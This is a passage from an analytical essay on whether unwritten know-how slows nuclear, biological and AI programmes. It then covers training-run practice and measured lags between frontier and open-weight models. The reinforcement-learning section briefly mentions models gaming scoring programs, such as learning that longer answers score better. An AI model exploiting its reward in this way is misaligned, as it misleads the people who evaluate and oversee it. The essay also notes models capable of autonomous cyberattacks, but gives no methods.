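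So it matters whether countries can produce the material without help. A gas centrifuge is a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argues that nearly all states could build the basic model, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or restricted imports. Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that technology had once been a barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

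He counted 14 countries that managed with a minimum of staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in his review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. The teams could be very small. Australia's project began with two engineers and had three to six researchers for its first three years.

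Kemp's explanation is that the technology stood still while ordinary countries' industrial abilities kept improving. A machine that needed the best workshops of the 1950s later needed only average ones. He makes this claim only about basic centrifuges, and he thinks export controls still make high-performance ones harder to build. Jenkins adds that controls force countries to develop the machines themselves and spend time on troubleshooting. The Iranian engineers' trouble with sweat on centrifuge parts is an example. Teams that worked "without outside help" also didn't necessarily start from nothing. The National Security Archive notes that West Germany and the Netherlands developed commercial centrifuges in unclassified programmes, which worried American officials. Pakistan had more direct help, since according to Dennis it seems to have acquired its enrichment know-how through A. Q. Khan's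 work at the European company URENCO.

Kemp does think one difficulty remains, which is running a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. Dennis makes a similar point about Libya. Khan reportedly promised it a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but it was unclear who in the country could have used one.

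*The threat of nuclear proliferation* reports that all of the earlier dedicated weapons projects succeeded, taking about seven years on average, while only three of the ten later ones have done so, despite better tools and more published information. Organisational weakness could help to explain the difference, but the later projects also faced inspections, air raids and diplomatic pressure. Jenkins counts nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and seven of them chose to stop or were persuaded to. The failure rate therefore overstates the effect of missing know-how, perhaps by a lot.

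### Biological weapons

Biological weapons need no rare material comparable to plutonium, so skill and organisation should account for more of the difficulty than they do with nuclear weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines state programmes and one terrorist group, and finds that money, equipment and documents did not guarantee results. The American and Soviet programmes spent decades and large sums and fell short of many of their aims. When Soviet managers moved production of one weapon to a new site in Kazakhstan, getting production working there took several years, even though the site had written procedures and some experienced staff.

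She attributes much of this to management. Scientists learn from one another when they can talk freely and stay in their posts, but a secret programme splits them into groups that know little of each other's work. The secrecy meant to protect a weapons programme therefore also slows its scientists' learning.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of failure. It had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its attempts to release biological agents in the early 1990s are not known to have hurt anyone. The group was capable of carrying out a dangerous project, since in 1995 it killed at least twelve people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to its rigid hierarchy and secrecy as reasons for the biological failure. But one group's failure can have many causes, and we can't test whether better management would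 have changed the outcome.

Kathleen Vogel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, criticises threat assessments that count only materials and published information. One of her examples is a laboratory in New York State that in 2002 made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Vogel found that the work depended on skills the laboratory had built up over years, although many commentators had taken it as proof that anyone with the recipe could do the same.

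James Revill and Catherine Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*, reply that these skills are becoming easier to acquire, so a barrier that held in the past may not hold in future. PCR also became easier to do. Revill and Jefferson could be right about this even if Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are right about why past programmes struggled.

### What carries over to AI training

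Dennis calls the absence of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, and other governments can use the extra time. Dennis gives no figure for the delay. In the cases least affected by a shortage of material, it seems to have ranged from a few weeks, for the Iranian centrifuges, to less than two and a half years, at Livermore. These figures come from physical engineering, which differs from training an AI model in several ways.

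The biggest difference is that software can be copied exactly. Weapons engineers found that no two batches of material were quite the same and that documents were never precise enough to guarantee an identical product. Even the Soviet copy differed slightly from the original. A copied training program is identical to the original, and anyone can enter the settings that the K2 Team published. The follower also doesn't need most of the manufacturing skill that took up so much of the Soviet and British effort, because it buys its chips from companies that have that skill. It still has to keep thousands of chips working together, and a program tuned for one set of machines may run badly on another.

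Practice is also much easier in AI than it was in weapons design. Weapons designers had few full tests, and each one destroyed the device and any nearby instruments. An AI engineer can train a small model, change one setting and train it again, and so discover that a detail matters without being told. Engineers can recover from mistakes even in a full-scale run, as the K2 Team did when it finished its largest model despite all the rollbacks. A laboratory that made mistakes like Livermore's in a training run would often notice within hours or days and could restart from a saved copy.

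Small trials can mislead, however, much as the first samples of plutonium did. The K2 Team's trials of batch size were inconclusive, and some problems, such as sudden jumps in the loss, may appear only in the big run. Even a rich laboratory can't attempt many runs of that size. Like the weapons designers, followers have to make expensive decisions from imperfect predictions, and it helps to have someone on the team who has done so before.

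Nobody has been through many frontier training runs, because the transformer dates only from 2017. Weapons designers said it took ten years to train a colleague fully, and no engineer has worked with transformers that long. A new AI team therefore has less experience to catch up on than a new weapons laboratory did in the 1980s. People who have worked on several frontier runs could still be as scarce as good weapons designers.

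The basic centrifuge stayed the same for decades while ordinary industry caught up with it. Something similar has happened to old AI models, which fits Hugging Face's estimate of how few people it would now take to pretrain a model like Llama 3. A frontier model is more like the high-performance centrifuge, which remains hard to build. Leading laboratories also replace their frontier models every few months. A country that tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans still had a usable weapon, but a laboratory that matched a frontier model four years late would have an obsolete one. Missing know-how that delays a follower by only a few months could therefore matter a great deal in AI. DeepSeek-AI's estimate of its whole lag is far shorter than the delay at Livermore.

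AI researchers also move more freely than weapons designers did, because they can usually resign and join a competitor. Weapons designers worked in closed government laboratories, and after the Cold War the United States paid for programmes to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills.

The lessons from weapons programmes about organisation and the supply of materials apply most directly to AI. Libya's case suggests that a government can buy equipment without acquiring the ability to run a project, and the same could happen to a government that buys chips. A shortage of chips also makes it hard to tell whether missing know-how delayed a laboratory, as a shortage of plutonium or uranium does for weapons programmes. A laboratory that fell behind despite having as many chips as the leaders would be a much better test, as Livermore was for weapons.

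## Which parts of a training run are not written down

Laboratories rarely publish working records of their training runs, but several have done so, and these records show what the engineers knew beforehand and what they had to find out along the way. Meta released an early one in 2022 with OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights. Newer records are more detailed. The K2 Team published the logs of 58 runs with *K2-Horizon*. Marin, a laboratory that does its work in the open, wrote a retrospective on a model with 32 billion weights that covers the repairs that failed as well as the one that worked.

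These records come from laboratories that are behind the frontier and publish everything, so they are good evidence about skills and overlooked details but poor evidence about what leading companies hide. When a leading company does not describe some stage of its work, outsiders cannot tell why.

The table applies the four questions about missing know-how to each stage of a run. The last column combines details that people overlook with skills they cannot put into words, because the records rarely make clear which is which.

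| Stage | What a follower can read | What the holder may refuse to say | What people overlook or cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | filtering methods, rough proportions | full list of sources and suppliers | which text is subtly bad |
| Design and settings | complete designs, formulas for settings | the newest improvements | which departures from a standard design are worth the risk |
| Small trial runs | forecasting methods | results of thousands of trials, including failures | which experiments are worth running |
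| Keeping chips working | software that saves and restarts a run | tools built for one company's machines | the quirks of new hardware |
| Instability | common causes, remedies, monitoring rules | remedies found at the largest scale | when to stop restarting and change the design |
| Reinforcement learning | algorithms, catalogues of failures | tasks and scoring programs | whether a rising score reflects real ability |
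| Evaluation | public tests and scoring software | private tests | when a result is too odd to trust |

### Choosing the data

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model of about a trillion weights. It gives the proportions of the training text, including 54.6 percent code and 14.9 percent general web text, and describes the filters at length. Microsoft kept the full list of datasets and suppliers secret, partly for competitive reasons.

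Finding the right proportions was harder than publishing them. For an earlier model, Microsoft's researchers compared a mixture that was about half code with one that leaned towards science and mathematics. In small trials, the science-heavy mixture did better on a held-out science test. They then trained a much larger model on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens per model, and the code-heavy mixture overtook the other on the same test midway through training. The researchers noticed that two sources with many near-duplicate documents made up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the other. They suspect the repetition helped small models but not large ones.

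Nobody at Microsoft knew this before those two runs, so nobody there could have warned a follower, though the warning now fits in one sentence. *K2-Horizon* reports a similar reversal, in which the best mixture for models of 1.5 billion weights was forecast to be the worst of three at 32 billion. But the K2 Team also estimated that the best and worst mixtures differed by only about two points on its benchmark average. A follower with a sensible but wrong mixture may therefore lose less than the effort spent on choosing mixtures suggests.

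Spotting bad text depends more on the person doing it. The K2 Team found that reading documents directly was one of its most valuable habits, and wrote a small program that displays random samples. The reader still has to recognise what is wrong with them. Microsoft's staff also read and label documents by hand, then use the labels to train classifiers that sort the rest. This is a modest form of black-boxing, since the classifier applies part of the reader's judgement to billions of pages.

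### Design, settings and trial runs

Followers usually copy most of a model's design from one that already works, and Hugging Face points out that they then benefit from years of other people's debugging.

Settings such as the learning rate used to require a good deal of guesswork or an expensive search. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, based the settings of a 20-billion-weight model on OpenAI's published values for GPT-3 because it couldn't afford to search for its own. There are now formulas for some of them. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of model size:

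η ≈ *k* / √*N*

Here η is the learning rate and *N* is the number of weights, in billions, that the model uses for each token. The value of *k* stayed between 0.00068 and 0.00086 across all six models. The largest model uses 23.6 billion weights per token, which gives a learning rate of about 0.00014, the value the team chose.

Some useful settings differ from common practice. Developers often lower the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining. Microsoft lowered it only to a tenth because its models then did better after reinforcement learning. It also switched off a random 15 percent of each layer's output during training, and knew of no one else who did this at such a high rate. Each choice can be written in one line, but a developer trying to catch up who copied the usual values would not find out what it had missed.

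To decide which changes to adopt, Microsoft trains a series of models of increasing size, which it calls a ladder. The method corrects for the fact that many improvements fade as models grow. Researchers first fit a curve to the existing design:

*L* = *A* · *C*^(−α) + *E*

*L* is the error on held-out text and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and *A* and α describe how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows. Suppose a new design reaches error *L*′ with compute *C*′. The researchers solve the equation for the compute the old design would need to reach *L*′, then divide it by *C*′. A result of 1.3 means the old design would need 30 percent more compute. They repeat this at each larger step of the ladder and keep the changes whose advantage lasts.

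The best design for a model can depend on which laboratory is training it. Microsoft tested two ways of arranging a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The alternative arrangement scored 1.03, a slight win, when the researchers counted arithmetic operations, but 0.82 when they measured time on their own machines, so they rejected it. A laboratory with different chips and software might reasonably choose the opposite, in which case a stolen copy of Microsoft's decision would mislead it.

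Developers are also starting to write down how to forecast the outcome of a large run. Marin trained a family of models called Delphi with a single recipe at increasing sizes. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance and came within 0.2 percent, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. That run used 10²³ operations, well below frontier scale. A forecast of the final loss also doesn't show whether training will become unstable.

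Published reports leave out two kinds of knowledge gained from trial runs. The first is the many ideas that didn't work, which labs either keep secret or don't bother to publish. Microsoft's researchers trained several thousand small models just to study data mixtures, and a lab trying to catch up without their results has to repeat some of that work. The second is a sense of what to test. Hugging Face's guide points out that nobody has the time or compute to test every component, let alone every combination. It suggests asking only whether a proposed change helps the intended use and whether it makes training better. Experienced researchers presumably choose better than that, but the guide doesn't explain how.

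### Keeping thousands of chips working

Large training runs often break down. According to *OPT* (2022), Meta's engineers trained the model on 992 chips and restarted it by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. They estimated that software had restarted it automatically at least 70 more times. During each manual restart, they paused the run and tested the machines to find the faulty ones. They took more than 100 servers out of service in all. The international team behind BLOOM, an open model of similar size from the same year, reported that one or two of its 384 chips failed each week.

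Two years later Meta had automated most of this. Its report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and the run lost less than a tenth of its time. By 2025 a small team could manage a run of moderate size. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days one person kept Marin's training run going. That person used Google's chips and mature software, so the run relied partly on skill that had already gone into the tools.

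Experience with one set of machines may not apply to another. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery from failures, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures. It also cites a study of 256 chips in which the same method fixed 73 percent. New hardware also brings new faults. In AI Council's *Model Systems*, the announcement of a talk on the 400-billion-weight model Trinity Large, the speaker promises to describe failures on brand-new chips. Know-how about hardware therefore goes out of date with each generation of chips, and the laboratories that install the new chips first also gain the new know-how first.

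### When the loss suddenly rises

Late in the first phase of pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model, around training step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. This was worse than chance, since guessing at random among the 250,624 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.4.

An engineer looking at that number has several suspects:

- **Bad text.** In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), engineers traced two early jumps to passages in which one token repeated from beginning to end.
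- **A hardware fault.** A chip or a network link may have corrupted a calculation.
- **The size of the adjustments.** The learning rate may be too high, or the optimiser, the software that turns errors into adjustments, may be relying on an outdated estimate of how large they should be.
- **The design.** Some part of the model may produce extreme numbers under certain conditions, and no amount of restarting will cure that.

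The simplest check when the loss spikes is to wait a few steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a Chinese model family called Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can leave a model answering test questions at random. Half of the spikes in the first phase of the K2 run lasted four steps or fewer. When the loss reached 18, the next check was to restart from the latest saved copy and see whether it happened again. If a spike doesn't recur, the most likely explanation is a temporary hardware fault, and the run can continue.

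The spike recurred when the engineers restarted from the copy saved at step 199,500. Six of ten attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps, which is too regular for a random fault. When they restarted from step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike. The best remaining explanation is that something had gone wrong in the saved copy, perhaps in combination with the text that came next. *Every FLOP Counts* also attributes such spikes to interactions between the data and the state of the optimiser. Text alone rarely explains them. The K2 Team's models of 7 and 32 billion weights trained on identical batches in the same order, but the smaller one needed 43 rollbacks and the larger 13.

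New spikes appeared a few hundred steps after the fix, and the team got past them only by rolling back again. Over the whole run, 35 of the 40 rollbacks followed a spike.

Reports disagree about whether training logs contain a warning before the loss spikes. The obvious candidate is the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the correction that the latest batch calls for. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report by the Allen Institute for AI, found that sharp rises in the gradient norm often came before rises in the loss. The K2 Team tested this statistically and found a signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when an unusually high norm nearly doubled the odds of one. That is too late to be much use, and the rise in the norm may already be part of the spike.

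#### What a program can do about it

The K2 Team automated the first response to abnormally high loss. Every 30 minutes, a program reads the latest 35 minutes of losses. If it finds ten steps in a row above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, it restarts the run from the last copy saved before the trouble began. Engineers have to reset those thresholds by hand whenever the normal level of the loss changes. The Ling team's software instead skips the harmful update and puts the batch back in the queue for later.

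None of this helps when the design is at fault. Marin's 32-billion-weight model had frequent spikes for its first 70,000 steps. The team asked outside experts, and some thought the run was doomed while others thought the graphs looked acceptable. With a reliable written rule, they would not have disagreed so widely. The team had its own reason for optimism, having noted in its log at the time that the model was far ahead of its earlier ones for the same amount of compute.

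The engineers first limited the size of the corrections. Then they limited the adjustments, but accidentally left that limit off for several thousand steps. They also made the software skip suspicious steps, on a tip from a researcher who had worked on OLMo. Each measure seemed to soften the spikes at most, and by step 80,000 the run was failing. They rebuilt the optimiser's records from an earlier copy, which kept the run going for a few thousand more steps, and then tried a different optimiser, which also failed.

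The team eliminated the spikes with QK-Norm, a small change that rescales two sets of numbers before the model uses them to decide which earlier words matter. They kept the old weights, added the change and resumed training. The loss recovered after about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps. The failed attempts had used little compute, about 0.02 trillion tokens against 6.4 trillion for the finished model.

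Other laboratories had already reported that QK-Norm stabilises large models, and Marin's engineers had considered it at the outset. They left it out because a smaller model and a trial run of a 70-billion-weight model had both been stable without it, and they later blamed "some hubris" for the decision. Because they knew about QK-Norm but underestimated its importance, this case is closest in the four-question test to a detail whose importance nobody recognised, except that here it was the followers who failed to recognise it.

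Later teams could learn from such cases. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-weight model that finished training without a single spike. The team used QK-Norm and other stabilising features after its first attempts ran into trouble with how the model distributed tokens among its experts. One topic of the talk that AI Council announced is the six changes the team made at once when this distribution began to collapse mid-run. That may be the right choice for a team in a hurry, but afterwards the team can't be sure which changes mattered.

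#### How much of the repair is still tacit

In 2022 Meta's engineers handled a diverging loss by lowering the learning rate and going back to an earlier saved copy of the model, and they recorded the details in a logbook. Today a new engineer can read about the causes of divergence, copy a stable design and install software that handles the routine cases. The engineer still has to judge how far to go back, and when to stop repairing a run and change its design.

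The first may not require deep skill. A program could go back to a slightly earlier checkpoint after every failed restart, but the K2 Team chose to leave the decision to a person. AI agents that debug runs might also take over that decision. The second is harder to automate, because a faulty design looks much like bad luck until repairs have failed. Still, the Marin team's detour was short and cheap, and its retrospective should make the next one shorter.

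### Reinforcement learning: environments and rewards

During reinforcement learning, a model works in an environment, such as a computer on which it can run code, and receives a score for its work, called a reward. The K2 Team published the software it used for this stage but says much less about why some choices worked. For example, it got a better coding model by starting from one already trained in mathematics than by starting from the general model. When it applied its mathematics recipe to its smallest model, the model's answers lost their variety, a failure called entropy collapse. Reinforcement learning works by comparing different attempts, so it can't continue once they are all alike. The team got round this by alternating between mathematics and coding.

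*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide drawn from four training programmes, catalogues training failures so that engineers can look them up by symptom. Its index has more than fifty entries. Some are reward problems, such as a model learning that longer answers score better whatever their content. Others arise where software written by different people connects. The guide calls another group "silent killers". The catalogue helps least with these, because an engineer can look up a failure only after noticing it.

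The environments are probably the largest secret at this stage. Leading companies publish little about the tasks they use or how they score them. An environment is mostly code and data, so a thief could copy it. Unlike a design idea, though, it might consist of thousands of separate tasks that took months to build. The skill lies in telling whether a rising score means that the model is getting better at the work or at exploiting the scoring program. This stage has been written about for less time than pretraining and accounts for more of the recent progress, so unwritten know-how is most likely to give the leaders an advantage here. Public records are too sparse to show how large that advantage is.

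### Evaluation

Public tests leak into training data. Microsoft's researchers found copies of almost every well-known test, usually with solutions, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They now judge progress on nearly 40 private tests, some bought from specialist suppliers and others built from internal code and conversations with earlier models. They published the weight they give each subject (coding counts for half) but not the tests. A lab trying to catch up without good private tests may pick the wrong data or design without realising it.

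Skill in reading results matters as well. Trivial differences in format, such as how a file marks the end of a line, can change scores. Microsoft's researchers say such effects make both new and experienced colleagues more likely to misinterpret results.

Near the end of training, Marin's model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but did reasonably well when the same questions appeared in a different format. The engineers discovered that they had accidentally trained on the test. They had fixed the data file, but an old copy still on their machines contained the questions in the second format, and training on it had hurt the model's performance in the first. Leaked test questions normally raise a score, so a less suspicious team might have blamed the model's mathematical ability and not investigated further.

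They also found that their shuffling method had put similar documents close together. They threw away the last 32,000 steps (1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the finished run) and repeated them with a better shuffle and cleaner data. The score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 percent. Both mistakes are now on record, so another team can check for them in an afternoon.

### Short secrets or team judgement?

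People disagree about what valuable knowledge the leading laboratories have. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it consists largely of algorithmic secrets. He also argued that the laboratories guard these secrets badly and that stealing them is probably China's best way to stay competitive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million come down to a few lines of code. In the talk *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, a co-author of Hugging Face's training guide, instead describes a messy process in which most decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

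The open records support the first view more than one might expect. QK-Norm takes a few lines of code and rescued a run that weeks of other work might not have saved. Microsoft's unusual learning-rate schedule is set by a single number. Sirovatka and colleagues replaced the usual method of balancing a model's experts with a formula with three adjustable constants, and published their values. If open laboratories keep finding improvements this compact, leading laboratories have surely found others that they haven't published.

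The same records also show why a list of such tricks is not enough. The Marin team had read about QK-Norm and still left it out. Microsoft's best arrangement of experts depended on its machines, and its best data mixture depended on the size of the model. Someone who stole a hundred such tricks would have to work out which ones suited their own chips and which ones the owner had since abandoned. They could do that by running trials if they had the compute and people who knew how to design them, so the tricks would be most useful to a laboratory that is already competent.

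Both sides have an interest in the answer. Amodei runs a company whose value depends partly on its secrets, and he wants governments to help protect them. Engineers, like other experts, benefit if their skill seems impossible to write down. The open laboratories' records can't settle how many $100 million secrets exist, because those laboratories are the wrong place to look for them. But the records do show that much of what looks like judgement gets written down within a year or two, once somebody has made the mistake and described it.

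The two views imply different dangers. If the value lies in short secrets, the main danger is that someone steals a file or that an employee memorises a secret before leaving. The victim still has its own copy, so it may never know about the theft. The thief and anyone the thief shares the secret with can use it immediately. But the gain comes only once, and it fades as the leading developers move on to new methods. Access controls and background checks are the natural defences.

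If the valuable knowledge is engineers' judgement, a laboratory's main danger is losing a team. Such a loss is easy to notice, and it weakens the old laboratory as well as strengthening the new one. The departing engineers need time, chips and colleagues before they are useful, but they can then solve problems that didn't exist when they left. Better pay and an interesting place to work do more to prevent these departures than server security does.

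The defences can also interfere with each other. A laboratory that lets each engineer see only one part of the run would lose less in any single theft, but the person watching the training loss would find it harder to learn what the people choosing the data already know. Secrecy slowed the scientists in biological weapons programmes in the same way. A company should restrict access like this if it thinks its advantage lies mainly in short secrets, but not if it thinks the advantage lies mainly in judgement.

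## Measuring how fast others have matched frontier models

The laboratories that publish their training records are behind the frontier, so those records cannot show how long it takes to catch up with a leader. Anyone can calculate this replication lag, the time a follower takes to match a leading model, from public dates and test scores. But the lag includes delays from every cause, such as a shortage of chips or a lack of interest, so missing know-how explains only part of it.

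### The procedure

Measuring how long others take to match a frontier model requires choosing a capability that a test can detect. A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is easiest to date, but a follower's model may do well on it and badly on everything else. An index combines many benchmarks into one score, which is less likely to mislead but doesn't show which skills the follower's model lacks. The strictest option is to count only copies of the original model. In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from scratch, used the same architecture and came within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks. Leading companies have since stopped publishing their architectures, so later measurements compare scores instead.

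The next step is to date the first demonstration of the capability. The end of the leader's training run would be the best date for judging know-how, because that is when somebody first had the skill. Outsiders rarely know that date, so they use the announcement or the public release, which can be months apart. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. A follower that matched o3 in mid-May 2025 would be about five months behind the announcement but only one month behind the release.

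The next step is to date the matches. The first follower to succeed ends the leader's monopoly, but the typical follower takes longer and is a better guide to how hard the skill is to acquire. Some analysts count the lag from when the leader reached the matched level, and others from when the leader surpassed it. Suppose a leader releases model A on 1 January and the stronger model B on 1 April, and a follower matches A on 1 May. The follower is four months behind by the first method and one month behind by the second.

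Dates alone show how fast a capability spreads, but the skill of producing it may not have spread at all. It also helps to record who made each match and what help they had, such as published papers, free software, donated chips, experienced staff or the leader's own model to train on.

### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI published in May 2020, is the best-documented case. Cottier looked for every comparable model that appeared up to September 2022. The table lists five of them.

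| Model | Developer | Date | Months after GPT-3's paper | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | finished December 2020 | 7 | its own scaling project, begun in 2019 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | finished about June 2021 | about 12 | free training software |
| PaLM | Google | published April 2022 | about 18, by estimated completion | Google's own chips and staff |
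| OPT-175B | Meta | published May 2022 | 23 | free training software and GPT-3's published design |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | published August 2022 | 26 | chips paid for by the start-up Zhipu AI |

If any better model counts as a match, DeepMind matched GPT-3 with Gopher seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. If only a deliberate, published copy counts, it took 23 months, until OPT-175B became the first to succeed. People outside DeepMind couldn't have known about the seven-month gap at the time, because the company didn't publish Gopher until December 2021. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had also held back its own paper by about four months, so counting from when it could have published would put DeepMind eleven months behind.

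Meta began only after most of the 23 months had passed. Its project took 78 days and a core team of 11 people, compared with 92 days and 25 people for OpenAI's. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million and Meta $1.7 million, and that trial runs and failures brought the totals to about $49 million and $6 million. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, account for most of the saving. Cottier considers the price of compute the main obstacle to building such a model, followed by a shortage of experienced people.

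Google had the chips, the data and the engineers, but paid less attention to what larger language models could do. A former Google engineer told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that building such a model might not have been a priority. DeepMind was already enlarging its models when GPT-3 appeared, and one of its researchers said that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". DeepMind's head start and Google's lack of interest explain most of the difference between their lags, so that difference is weak evidence about their skill.

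Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code beforehand, EleutherAI would have finished its 20-billion-weight model about two months sooner, and Meta would have finished OPT-175B about two weeks sooner. These are one researcher's judgements, with a range of one to six months for EleutherAI. They fit the idea that experienced engineers rely less on written instructions, since Meta's staff could probably have written most of that code themselves.

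Experience also changes the bill. Cottier's model of a project's compute budget, *B*, amounts to:

*B* = *P* · *K* · *D* / *U*

*P* is what the final run would cost at the standard rental price if the chips ran at their full theoretical speed. For a copy of GPT-3 on 2022 chips, *P* was about $0.8 million. *K* is the total compute, including trial runs and failures, divided by the compute in the final run. *D* is the share of the rental price that the developer actually pays, and *U* is the share of the theoretical speed that its software achieves.

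Cottier's illustration uses *K* = 2, *D* = 0.3 and *U* = 0.5 for a leading laboratory, which gives about $1 million, and *K* = 5, *D* = 0.63 and *U* = 0.3 for a small team with some experience, which gives about $8.6 million. The leading laboratory's cheaper chips account for roughly a factor of two in the difference, and its fewer failures and faster software for a factor of four. Cottier chose these values by rough judgement. The final estimates were a little higher, at about $2 million for a top laboratory and $10 million for four people with two years of relevant experience between them. In 2022 a follower with enough money could therefore make up for a good deal of missing skill.

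EleutherAI did not have that money, and its founders never achieved their goal of replicating GPT-3. A cloud company donated the chips for their 20-billion-weight model, and two people did most of the work. They had already trained several smaller models, and one of them told Cottier that the team "probably got a bit lucky" to succeed with so little testing. Cottier was 85 percent confident that the only organizations to build anything comparable to GPT-3 up to 2022 were companies that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million, or partnerships that included such a company.

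### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company did not publish its method. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek-AI released R1 with its weights and a paper on how to train it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) gives the same lag for R1 on a general index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

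The measured lag depends on the starting and finishing dates chosen. DeepSeek-AI showed a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, only 69 days after o1-preview. In its R1 paper, it compared R1 with the full version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, 46 days before R1.

Several other companies introduced reasoning models at about the same time. Google released an experimental one in December 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. xAI followed with Grok-3 mini on 19 February 2025, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. DeepSeek and Moonshot were therefore about a month ahead of these two well-funded American companies. Different priorities are a likelier explanation for Anthropic's later release than less skilled engineers.

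DeepSeek-AI already had most of the necessary skill, so the 130 days do not measure how long it takes to learn it from nothing. It had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and in December it finished V3, the strong general model that it turned into R1. A laboratory without a model like V3 would have had to build one first. OpenAI's release had also shown that the approach worked. The case is good evidence that a secret method protects a leader for only a few months against a follower this well prepared.

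### The gap in late 2026

Most current measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Raschka uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

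On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day because Moonshot AI had not released anything better. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period, so its figure of four months for January to May 2026 includes this waiting time. Two other choices lower the figure. Epoch AI counts the lag from the last day on which the leader was not clearly ahead, and it accepts a match if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test scores. If a match required the open-weight model's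 best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at a similar figure by a different route. It uses data from the evaluation group METR on task horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The lag *T* follows from the leaders' doubling time *d* and the ratio *R* between the closed and open horizons:

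*T* = *d* · log₂ *R*

Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months and were 1.74 times as long as those of open models, so *T* is about 4.4 months.

Followers trail further in cybersecurity. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported Epoch AI's finding that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

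Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked at a single ability, building complete cyberattacks without human help, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to show. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written five months after Mythos Preview was announced, they reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the gap between the two models was closer to four months. Their figure is shorter than Barry's partly because a follower can gain one ability before it matches the leader across a whole index. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and was warning about its weak safeguards, which gives Anthropic a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is.

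The longest estimate is a warning about a gap that may open. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, and blamed export controls, immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. The warning doesn't contradict Raschka's measurement, a week later, of a three-month gap for a Chinese model.

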